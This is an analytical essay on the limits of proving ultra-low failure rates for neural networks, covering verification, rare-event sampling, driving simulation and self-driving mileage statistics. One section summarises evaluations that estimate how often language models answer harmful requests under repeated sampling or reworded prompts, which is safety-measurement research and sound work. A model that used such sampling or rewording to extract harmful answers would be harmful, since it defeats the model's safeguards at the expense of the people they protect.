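Being confident that a program has no faults requires a description of what it should do. For a reactor shutdown program, that description can be a rule such as "if the pressure exceeds a certain value, drop the control rods". Nobody has written a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian, so developers supply examples instead. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) points out that a data set is at best an incomplete description of the problem.

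They nevertheless try to carry the idea of a faultless program over to networks, by splitting a network's error rate into three parts:

- the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on the task;
- the approximation error, which is the gap between that and the best network of the chosen design;
- the estimation error, which is the gap between the best network of that design and the one that training produced.

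Good engineering could in principle reduce the second and third parts to zero, and Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose that assessors treat a careful training process as evidence that it has done so. The Bayes error would remain. It is above zero whenever the right answer is itself uncertain, for example when two people disagree about what is in a dark image. A network with no other source of error would still fail at this rate, and no amount of testing could justify claiming a lower one. If the Bayes error were one in a million images, a network that processes ten images a second would make a mistake about every 28 hours. To meet a limit of 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour, no more than about one in 36 million of those mistakes could be dangerous.

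The evidence that the other two parts are zero is also weak. Zhao, Banks and colleagues cite research on training methods that find the best possible settings for a network, but that research concerns error on the training examples, and a network can get all of those right and still fail on new images. They say that quantifying how most development activities affect the error rate is an open challenge, and they expect assessors will have to rely on expert judgment and records of similarly built networks.

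Neural network designs change every few years, so few methods have a long track record, and the networks with public error rates fail many orders of magnitude too often to reach the ultra-low range. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, allows for failures in the road data because AI systems "do fail in operation". Without a belief in zero failures, the floor that Bishop and colleagues found applies again. To reach an expected failure rate of 10^-9, an assessor has to start with some confidence that the rate is 10^-9 or lower and explain where that confidence comes from.

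### What formal verification proves about a network

Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks. A typical tool takes a set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in each pixel. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating limits on each intermediate value. If the limits on the final layer rule out every wrong label, the tool has proved that the network answers correctly on the whole set. If the limits are too loose to prove this, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation, or searches for an input that the network mislabels.

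An annual competition compares these tools. The table lists some of the networks from its reports for the last two years, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The network sizes were the same in both years.

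| Network | Parameters | Input values | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties, spread over 45 small networks |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Stable and consistent answers near test points; some limits on the output for given input ranges |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The same label when pixels change by up to 1/255 |
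| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The same label near chosen test images |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Tools attempt the networks in this list but do not always succeed. The team behind one of the competing tools proposed the vision transformers as a test and made them unusually shallow and narrow because ordinary ones are so hard to verify. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 of the 3,618 problems in 2026. Both reports call neural network verification an open problem.

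The limit on network size is the part of the difficulty most likely to ease. The tool that came second in 2026 was new, and its two developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. Faster progress of this kind could make it possible to verify much larger networks. But most of the properties for image networks concern only inputs close to particular images, and a faster tool doesn't change that. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and a proof that one of them is stable around a correctly labelled photograph is not evidence about the other 40%.

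Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe how an assessor could turn such proofs into a prior. Suppose the inputs lie along a line and a tool has verified an interval around each of many points. If all inputs are equally likely and the intervals cover all but a share ε of the line, the failure probability is at most ε. The assessor then reduces their confidence in this bound to allow for the chance that the tool is wrong or that an interval contains inputs with different correct answers.

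This works on a line but not for photographs. For the vision transformers, the verified set around one image allows three of 256 brightness levels for each of 3,072 values, so it covers about one in 10^5,900 of all possible images. That fraction overstates the problem, because most possible images are meaningless noise, but a new photograph of a street practically never matches an old one to within one brightness step in every pixel. Almost every image the network receives in use will therefore lie outside the verified sets. Dong and colleagues add that complete robustness, meaning robustness to every small change of every input, will very rarely be achievable. They prefer to estimate how often small changes cause errors, which is useful but again statistical. Some competition tools also use sampling for their largest networks and so give only a probabilistic guarantee.

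The proofs themselves may be wrong. Most tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers can count as a failure on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules in 2026 partly because the old ones allowed two tools to give opposite answers and both be counted as right. Ladner and colleagues generally don't know the correct answer to a problem in advance, and a tool loses 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it earns for a correct one. One tool's verdict that no failure exists is based on a search its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". An assessor who wanted 99.99% confidence from a proof would need to know how often such tools are wrong.

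Verification is most convincing for networks with few inputs and a written specification, such as the collision-avoidance networks. These have only five inputs, so verified regions can cover a large part of the inputs they will ever receive. Assessors could reasonably hold a strong prior for such a network, as they could for a small conventional program.

### The case for prior evidence, and its authors' later view

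The best argument for relying on prior evidence is based on the chance that a whole fleet completes its lifetime without a failure. If an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it never fails, however long it runs. A fleet that flies 100 million hours has about the same chance of completing them without a failure if the failure rate is 10^-9 per hour. The argument therefore replaces a failure rate that nobody can measure with a 90% probability that an expert can discuss sensibly, and it requires no testing.

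The two claims differ in what happens if things go wrong. At a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour, the expected number of failures over the fleet's lifetime is 0.1. If the program instead has a 10% chance of containing a fault that causes one failure per million hours, the expected number is ten, unless somebody notices the fault and grounds the fleet. All the aircraft run the same program, so an assessor's mistake about it applies to the whole fleet.

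A probability of no faults is even more useful when a simple channel backs up a complicated one. If a network fails on one demand in 10,000 and a small shutdown program has a 1% probability of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10^-4 × 10^-2, or 10^-6. This is because the pair never fails if the program is faultless, and at worst fails whenever the network does if the program is faulty. The calculation assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two channels are unrelated, which would be wrong if both channels reflected the same misunderstanding of what the system should do. Unlike multiplying two failure rates, it does not assume that the channels fail on different inputs. The assessor needs prior confidence only in the small program, since testing can establish the failure probability required of the network.

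In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written twenty years after they submitted their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini found that paper's basic message still valid. Faster computers had made long simulated tests of software practical, but the results were still open to doubt because the test equipment or the checking of answers could be wrong. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10^9 demands, compared with once in 10^7 for the one at Sizewell B.

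Littlewood and Strigini thought that if they had to rewrite their paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be that a claim is true. One consequence is that good engineering practice, which prevents, finds or rules out faults, supports a probability that the program has none. It does not support a particular failure rate above zero, although standards such as IEC 61508 link recommended practices to levels defined by such rates. They thought it astonishing that the users of IEC 61508 still had no agreed view of what following the practices for a given level entitles them to claim. They were also disappointed by how little anyone had learned from two decades of use. Formal methods had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, a prior of 99% or 99.99% is a matter of opinion.

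Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some readers credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand, below which nobody can claim a failure rate for software. They had proposed no such limit and called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd, since a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. Others argued that because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9, aviation regulators were right to certify software without a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if a probabilistic argument gives little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, engineers and the public are better off knowing that.

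## Whether simulation can shorten the test

Simulation can shorten a test that needs thousands of years of operation if the simulation runs faster than real time. It may also let testers skip uneventful hours and concentrate on dangerous situations, as long as they correct for how rarely those situations occur in real operation.

### Running the software faster than in service

Butler and Finelli calculated what speed alone can achieve. Let a function receive K inputs per hour, and let the tester need R hours to run one input. If the function may fail with probability P in a mission of t hours, a function exactly at this limit will on average fail for the first time after a test of

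D ≈ R × K × t / P

A lower K shortens the test because the limit applies to hours of service, so a function that runs less often can fail on a larger share of its inputs and still meet the limit. The table gives their figures for a ten-hour mission, with P at 10^-9 and a tenth of a second per test, except for the second and last columns, which are calculated from the same numbers.

| Inputs in service | Failure probability allowed per input | Expected test time to the first failure | Failure-free test at 95% confidence |
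|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 2.8×10^-15 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 1 a second | 2.8×10^-14 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1.7×10^-12 | 1,900 years | 5,700 years |
| 1 an hour | 10^-10 | 32 years | 95 years |
| 1 a day | 2.4×10^-9 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| 1 a month | 7.2×10^-8 | 16 days | 48 days |

Butler and Finelli thought this was less promising than it looks. Nobody can slow a flight-control system from ten inputs a second to one a day. Functions that run less often also tend to do more work each time, so R grows as K falls. If R grew in proportion, the saving would disappear.

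Some learned components run rarely. Suppose a network examines one photograph of an aircraft engine each morning. A hundred machines could finish the four-year test in about two weeks, but someone would have to supply 1.25 billion different photographs, each labeled with the right answer.

Computers are much faster now than when Butler and Finelli wrote. Ten thousand machines, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete even the test in the first row in 125 days. Running time therefore no longer makes such a test impossible for a small control program with simple simulated surroundings. A network that processes ten camera images a second is harder to test this way, because each machine would have to generate and process 10,000 realistic images a second.

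### Making rare failures common

Measuring a failure probability takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. In n runs with failure probability p, the tester expects np failures, and the count typically varies by √(np), so the relative error is about

1 / √(np)

Estimating a failure probability p to within a relative error of 10% takes 100 failures. If p is 10^-9, that means 10^11 runs, compared with three billion for the failure-free test. Rare-event estimation is designed to reduce this number by sampling dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

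The simplest form is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and g(x) the probability that the tester gives it in the test. Then

failure probability = sum of f(x) over all x that fail = sum of g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] over all x that fail

The tester draws situations from g and counts each failure as f(x)/g(x) failures. A failure in a situation that is a thousand times more likely under g than under f counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test.

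Suppose that a system's behaviour depends only on a crosswind, whose strength x follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when x exceeds 6, which has a probability of 9.9×10^-10. If the tester draws x from a bell curve centred on 6 instead, half the runs fail, and each failure has the weight

f(x) / g(x) = e^(18 − 6x)

At x = 6 the weight is 1.5×10^-8, and it falls as x increases. The variation between weights adds some error, but about 700 runs are enough to reach a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling needs 10^11 runs.

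Now suppose the system also fails when x is below −5, a strong wind from the other side, and the tester doesn't know this. The true failure probability is then 2.9×10^-7, nearly all of it from the side the tester overlooked. A run drawn from the curve around 6 falls below −5 with a probability of about 2×10^-28, so 700 runs will practically never include such a run. The tester reports a failure probability of about 10^-9, which is 290 times too low. The error bar is still only about 10%, because the tester calculates it from the same runs.

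The estimate is still unbiased. In about one test out of 10^25, a run would fall below −5 and have such a large weight that the tester would report a failure "probability" of around 10^18. These rare, absurd results raise the average to the right value. Proving that an estimator is unbiased therefore does little to protect against missing a whole kind of failure.

Testers can draw half the runs from the original distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 2 and so prevents the absurd results. The missing failures are still hard to find, because runs from the original distribution produce a wind below −5 only once in 3.5 million. To rule out an unknown kind of failure with a probability of 10^-9, the tester would need three billion of these runs without a failure of that kind, which is the same failure-free test that simulation was meant to shorten.

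This difficulty affects every choice of g. Probabilities add up to one, so a distribution that makes some situations more frequent has to make others less frequent. If the failures are among those it makes less frequent, importance sampling finds them more slowly than plain sampling would. Guaranteeing a shorter test therefore requires knowing something about where the failures can be. Engineers know that a heavier load never makes a steel beam safer, so they can concentrate on heavy loads, but nobody has a comparable rule for the images that a pedestrian detector gets wrong.

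### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting searches for the failures as it goes. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks. For an image classifier, their score is the margin by which the network prefers a wrong label to the right one. It is negative while the network is right and reaches zero when it fails. The method works as follows:

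1. Draw N random inputs from the assumed distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the inputs in the proportions in which they would occur above the threshold.
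5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares of inputs that survived each round. A probability of 10^-9 takes nine rounds if a tenth of the inputs survive each one. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps for each copy, as in the first experiment by Webb and colleagues, the network has to run about 80 million times. If the inputs in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than a thousand times as many runs for the same precision.

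That experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 undesirable behaviours were possible and the other 328 were not. Splitting found an example of all 172, while ten billion plain samples missed the eight rarest. Neither method reported any of the impossible behaviours. Splitting typically took about three seconds, and plain sampling three minutes. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare them.

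Webb and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset that splitting gives an unbiased estimate if the score varies continuously and the sampling in each round is perfect. In practice, the sampling is imperfect because copies remain somewhat similar to the inputs they came from. Webb and colleagues found that keeping much more than a tenth of the inputs in each round biased their estimates.

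The score also has to rise as inputs get closer to a failure. Suppose a pedestrian detector struggles in fog and also misses anyone carrying a large mirror. Its confidence falls gradually as fog thickens, so the method keeps foggy images from one round to the next. If the detector stays fully confident about pedestrians until the mirror appears, the scores don't lead the method towards mirrors, and it may discard every image close to that kind of failure. The estimate would then cover only failures in fog, even if mirrors caused most of the failures. Running the method again with different random numbers would probably give the same answer, so agreement between runs wouldn't reveal the omission.

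### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) published the best-known application to driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They simulated traffic in which other cars change lanes, brake and accelerate as often as drivers do in recorded traffic. In a second version, a neural network sometimes made a nearby car do something dangerous, such as cutting in. They trained this network only on moments when a crash could soon follow, which were about 0.2% of the total on a two-lane motorway. They then weighted each crash by how likely its sequence of manoeuvres would have been in ordinary traffic.

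On the two-lane motorway, the tested driving model crashed in 1.6 of every ten million ordinary tests and in 3.2 of every thousand tests with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the distributions of crash type and impact speed. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Ratio |
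|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove round a track while its software reacted to simulated traffic. The savings in these rows are the most impressive but also the least well checked, because nobody could run the 25 million laps needed to confirm them.

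The simulated results are good evidence that importance sampling can work on a complicated task. Feng and colleagues could confirm them because they also ran 234 million ordinary tests, which at the measured rate produced about 37 crashes. That many crashes is enough to check the overall crash rate to within about 27%, but a kind of crash that made up 3% of the total would have appeared about once. Comparison with ordinary traffic also showed that when Feng and colleagues trained the dangerous traffic by a more common method, the weighted result underestimated the crash rate, which is the same error as in the crosswind example.

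Nobody could make that comparison at an ultra-low failure rate. At 100 kilometres an hour, the measured crash rate is about 4×10^-5 per hour, which is in Butler and Finelli's moderate region. A comparison based on 30 crashes at 10^-9 per hour would take 30 billion simulated hours. Anyone able to run that many hours would have little need for the accelerated method, so those who relied on it would have to trust that it had missed nothing.

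### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how accurate such estimates are at probabilities down to 10^-9. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed each model eight kinds of random strings, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They asked how often a particular token, a word or piece of a word, would be the model's top prediction for what comes next.

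They obtained reference values by running each model on 4.3 billion strings of each kind, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. The table converts the published squared errors into the typical factors by which the estimates were wrong.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
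| Extrapolation from the model's internal activity | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling that changes each position in the string independently | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk through whole strings | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of five is useful when the probability could be anywhere within four orders of magnitude. But the table makes the methods look better than they are. Many of their raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values of other tokens. In a real safety assessment, there would be no reference values to fit the formula to.

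Extrapolation can produce an estimate without finding a string that triggers the rare token. The method records the model's internal activity on 65,000 strings, splits each record into two parts, and combines parts from different strings into 4.3 billion artificial records. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but they are only uncorrelated. With many more strings, its accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below that of importance sampling. As with redundant channels, the assumption of independence replaced most of the testing and caused the remaining error.

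In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran multilevel splitting on the internal activity of the same three models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation overestimated their probabilities. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Extrapolation beat splitting when the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, because it mostly erred on the safe side by overestimating.

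The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to internal activity, so it can reach patterns that no real string produces. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of that distribution, and they describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%.

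They also mention a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and colleagues that calculates such probabilities without sampling and can beat sampling even for rare events. So far it applies only to wide, untrained networks with random weights.

Other studies estimate much higher probabilities, those of harmful answers from language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response to each, and 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly varied responses to each. They also sampled from an altered model that gives harmful answers more readily, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's probabilities. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer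 samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 responses. But innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability across a population of users.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test set to try to predict the worst case among many more requests. For each test request, the method estimates the probability p of a harmful output and calculates the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

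The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of 250 and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

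These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They are useful for deciding whether to release a chatbot to ten thousand users, but a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would have to stay accurate across six orders of magnitude.

### The rate in the simulator and the rate in the world

Rare-event estimation can at best give the failure rate for the simulated situations at the assumed frequencies. The real-world failure rate may differ because the component may behave differently in real situations, and those situations may occur more or less often than assumed. More simulation reduces the random error in the estimate, but not the error caused by these differences.

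In image experiments, Webb and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as e^(−250), or about 10^-109. This is the chance that a random small change to one picture of a handwritten digit alters the network's answer. No claim about a physical system could be that strong. Dong and colleagues build on such local probabilities, but they need the operational profile to estimate the probability of failure in use.

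A simulated test of a language model runs the actual model, so the main doubt is whether the inputs occur as often as they would in real use. A driving simulator adds doubts about whether its images, its physics and the behaviour of other drivers are realistic. Feng and colleagues reason that their ordinary simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because it comes entirely from recorded driving. But they compared the accelerated traffic with ordinary traffic in the same simulator, so the agreement between the two doesn't test whether the ordinary traffic represents real-world safety. They also varied mainly the road layout and the movement of other vehicles and left weather for later work, although a neural network that processes camera images is likely to have many of its dangerous failures in rain or low sun.

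Small errors in frequencies can compound. In the driving simulator, the probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities of the manoeuvres that lead to it. If a crash depends on ten manoeuvres and each is 20% too rare in the simulator, the crash will be about nine times too rare.

Conditions that tend to occur together cause larger errors in the simulated failure rate. Suppose a detector fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the lens is dirty, and each condition holds one thousandth of the time. A simulator that samples the conditions independently produces the combination with a probability of 10^-9. If, when the sun is low, the road is wet a tenth of the time and the lens is independently dirty a tenth of the time, the true probability is 10^-5. The simulated failure rate would be 10,000 times too low, even though each condition's frequency was correct.

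Testers can look for such errors by replaying real recordings and checking whether the simulated component does what the real one did. Let δ be the share of real hours that the simulator gets wrong. In the worst case, each of those hours hides a dangerous failure, so for each hour of operation

failure probability in the world ≤ failure probability in the simulator + δ

If n randomly chosen hours all replay correctly, δ is below 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that δ is below 10^-9 at that confidence, the testers need three billion hours of recordings.

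Most mismatches would be harmless, so this bound is very cautious. Suppose the simulator is wrong in one hour in a million, and misses a dangerous failure in only one in a thousand of those hours. It would miss only 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour. But testers would need to see about 3,000 mismatches, none of them dangerous, to show with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand is dangerous. At one mismatch per million hours, collecting them would again take three billion hours of recordings. Engineers could instead provoke mismatches on a test track, but they would have to know which ones to provoke.

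Common events are much easier to compare between the simulator and real traffic. If the simulator reproduces how often real drivers brake hard or pass within a second of each other, it is probably a good model of everyday traffic. To rely on it for a failure rate of 10^-9, an assessor must still assume that the rarest failures have the same causes as the common near misses. A car whose detector misses a pedestrian entirely may not brake hard before hitting them.

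Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure than when it finds none. Engineers can recreate a simulated crash on a test track and see whether the real car makes the same mistake. If it does, and the situation is common enough on real roads, they have shown that the car misses its target without waiting for an accident. If the simulator can't produce a failure, they have to encounter it on the road before they can recreate it, which takes a billion hours of driving on average for a failure that occurs once in a billion hours.

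## How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver

Self-driving cars let us check this arithmetic against what has happened on the road. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, cars from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

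Kalra and Paddock used a comparative target, which requires the car to cause less harm per mile than human drivers do. This target is much easier to test than an absolute one, such as 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour, which does not depend on how well people drive.

### RAND's three questions

The benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles. At that rate, we would expect 0.014 deaths in Google's 1.3 million miles, so the absence of any was no evidence that its cars were safer or less safe than human drivers.

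Kalra and Paddock first asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The failure-free formula gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 22 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

Since no car is perfect, they next asked how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. If x people die, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. Setting this to a chosen precision δ gives

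x = (1.96 / δ)² and n = x / λ

For δ = 0.2, the fleet has to cause 96 deaths. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

The last question was how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are better than people. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the true rate of the cars. Then

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on the power of the test. For a car with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. With z₂ = 0, the test requires 5 billion miles, but its power is only 50%, so the better car would fail the test half the time. Raising the power to 80% increases z₂ to 0.842 and the distance to 11 billion miles.

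Injuries and crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles. The table gives the miles required for all three and the time the 100-car fleet would take to drive them.

| What the cars have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
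| Their own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They also considered their figures optimistic, because they treated the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If that trend continued, human drivers would in about nine years become as safe as a self-driving car that started out 20% safer and never improved. The 100-car fleet would need far longer than that to demonstrate the 20% difference.

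### The size of the improvement decides the distance

For a car that is better by a share A, λ₁ equals (1 − A)λ₀, and the formula becomes

n = (1 − A) / A² × (z₁ + z₂)² / λ₀

Because A is squared, it takes very many miles to show a small improvement. With 80% power, showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

The formula fails for large improvements. For an improvement of 80%, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even if there are no deaths. Driving 177 million miles without a death would give only 86% confidence. The formula replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. A car 80% better than human drivers would cause an average of 0.39 deaths in 177 million miles. With 80% power, that condition is met only for improvements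 of up to about 31%, but Kalra and Paddock apply the formula to much larger ones.

An exact test uses the Poisson distribution itself. The table gives the shortest exact test with at least 80% power for each improvement.

| Improvement on the human death rate | RAND's formula, 80% power | Deaths expected in that distance | Exact test | Deaths allowed | Power of the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
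| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | 99 | 12.9 billion miles | 121 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 6 | 1.8 billion | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 177 million | 0.39 | 580 million | 2 | 87% |
| 90% | 70 million | 0.08 | 435 million | 1 | 92% |
| 95% | 31 million | 0.02 | 275 million | 0 | 86% |

The exact distances are longer in every row, but they still fall by a factor of 47 from top to bottom. The "billions of miles" often quoted from the RAND report therefore apply to cars that are only slightly better than human drivers. For a car that prevented nearly all deaths, a few hundred million miles could be enough to show that it is safer.

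### The choice of distribution and the burden of proof

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, also objects to using the bell curve and finds it in similar calculations for Mobileye and Volvo. Using exact Poisson limits for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young concludes that "only millions" of miles are typically enough.

The objection to the bell curve is right, but it can't explain the lower figure, because exact limits lengthen RAND's tests. The figure is lower mainly because Young asks a different question. He asks how many miles would validate a "Vision Zero" objective, with few or no fatal crashes. This resembles RAND's first question, whose answer was 275 million miles. A car 20% better than human drivers would have a 9% chance of completing that distance without a death.

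Young also uses a variant called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. At RAND's death rate for human drivers, it requires 211 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. However, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Templeton (2017), in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, disputes the goal rather than the mathematics, arguing that developers should only have to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, not that it is 10% or 20% safer. Teenagers get a licence after a very basic test and lose it if their driving record is bad. Templeton would similarly start cars with simulation and supervised driving, then run a closely watched trial without safety drivers, and withdraw the cars if incidents became too frequent.

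Kalra and Paddock accept that a test for "not much worse" than a human driver could need fewer miles. How many fewer depends on what counts as much worse. If a car is exactly as safe as a human driver, an exact test of whether it is less than twice as deadly needs 890 million miles for 82% power. The car passes if there are no more than 12 deaths. That distance is far less than 11 billion miles but more than three times Waymo's total.

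Templeton's proposal goes further by letting the car keep driving until the evidence shows it is more dangerous than human drivers. This moves the risk from the developer to other road users. A car twice as deadly as human drivers would have to drive about 850 million miles before a test at 95% confidence had an 82% chance of detecting the difference. It would kill about 18 people in that distance, nine more than human drivers would. A car ten times as deadly would be much easier to detect, because two deaths within 33 million miles would be enough, and the car would have an 87% chance of causing at least that many.

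Injuries give an earlier warning than deaths. If injuries rose in step with deaths, the same test would identify the car that is twice as dangerous after about 12 million miles. Templeton's approach is therefore sensible for finding cars that are unsafe in ordinary ways, but it works less well for a car that has few minor crashes and occasionally makes a fatal mistake that people would not make.

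A smaller problem with all the distances above is that the formulas treat deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. If every fatal crash killed two people, 96 deaths would come from only 48 independent events, and measuring the death rate to within 20% would take twice as many miles. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths avoids this, but the human benchmark must then also be a rate of fatal crashes.

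### What driverless cars have recorded

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes on a data hub. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

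The headline result is that Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. The more exact figure is 94.82%. If 55 is 94.82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had 58 such crashes and Waymo had three.

The comparison is informative even with only three events. The exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.62 to 8.77, which is 85% to 99% lower than 58. The table applies the same method to the hub's other main outcomes.

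| Outcome, over 271.3 million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals cover only the randomness in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact. The hub's figures for December 2025, when Waymo had driven 171 million miles, already imply three serious crashes, against 38 expected at the human benchmark rate.

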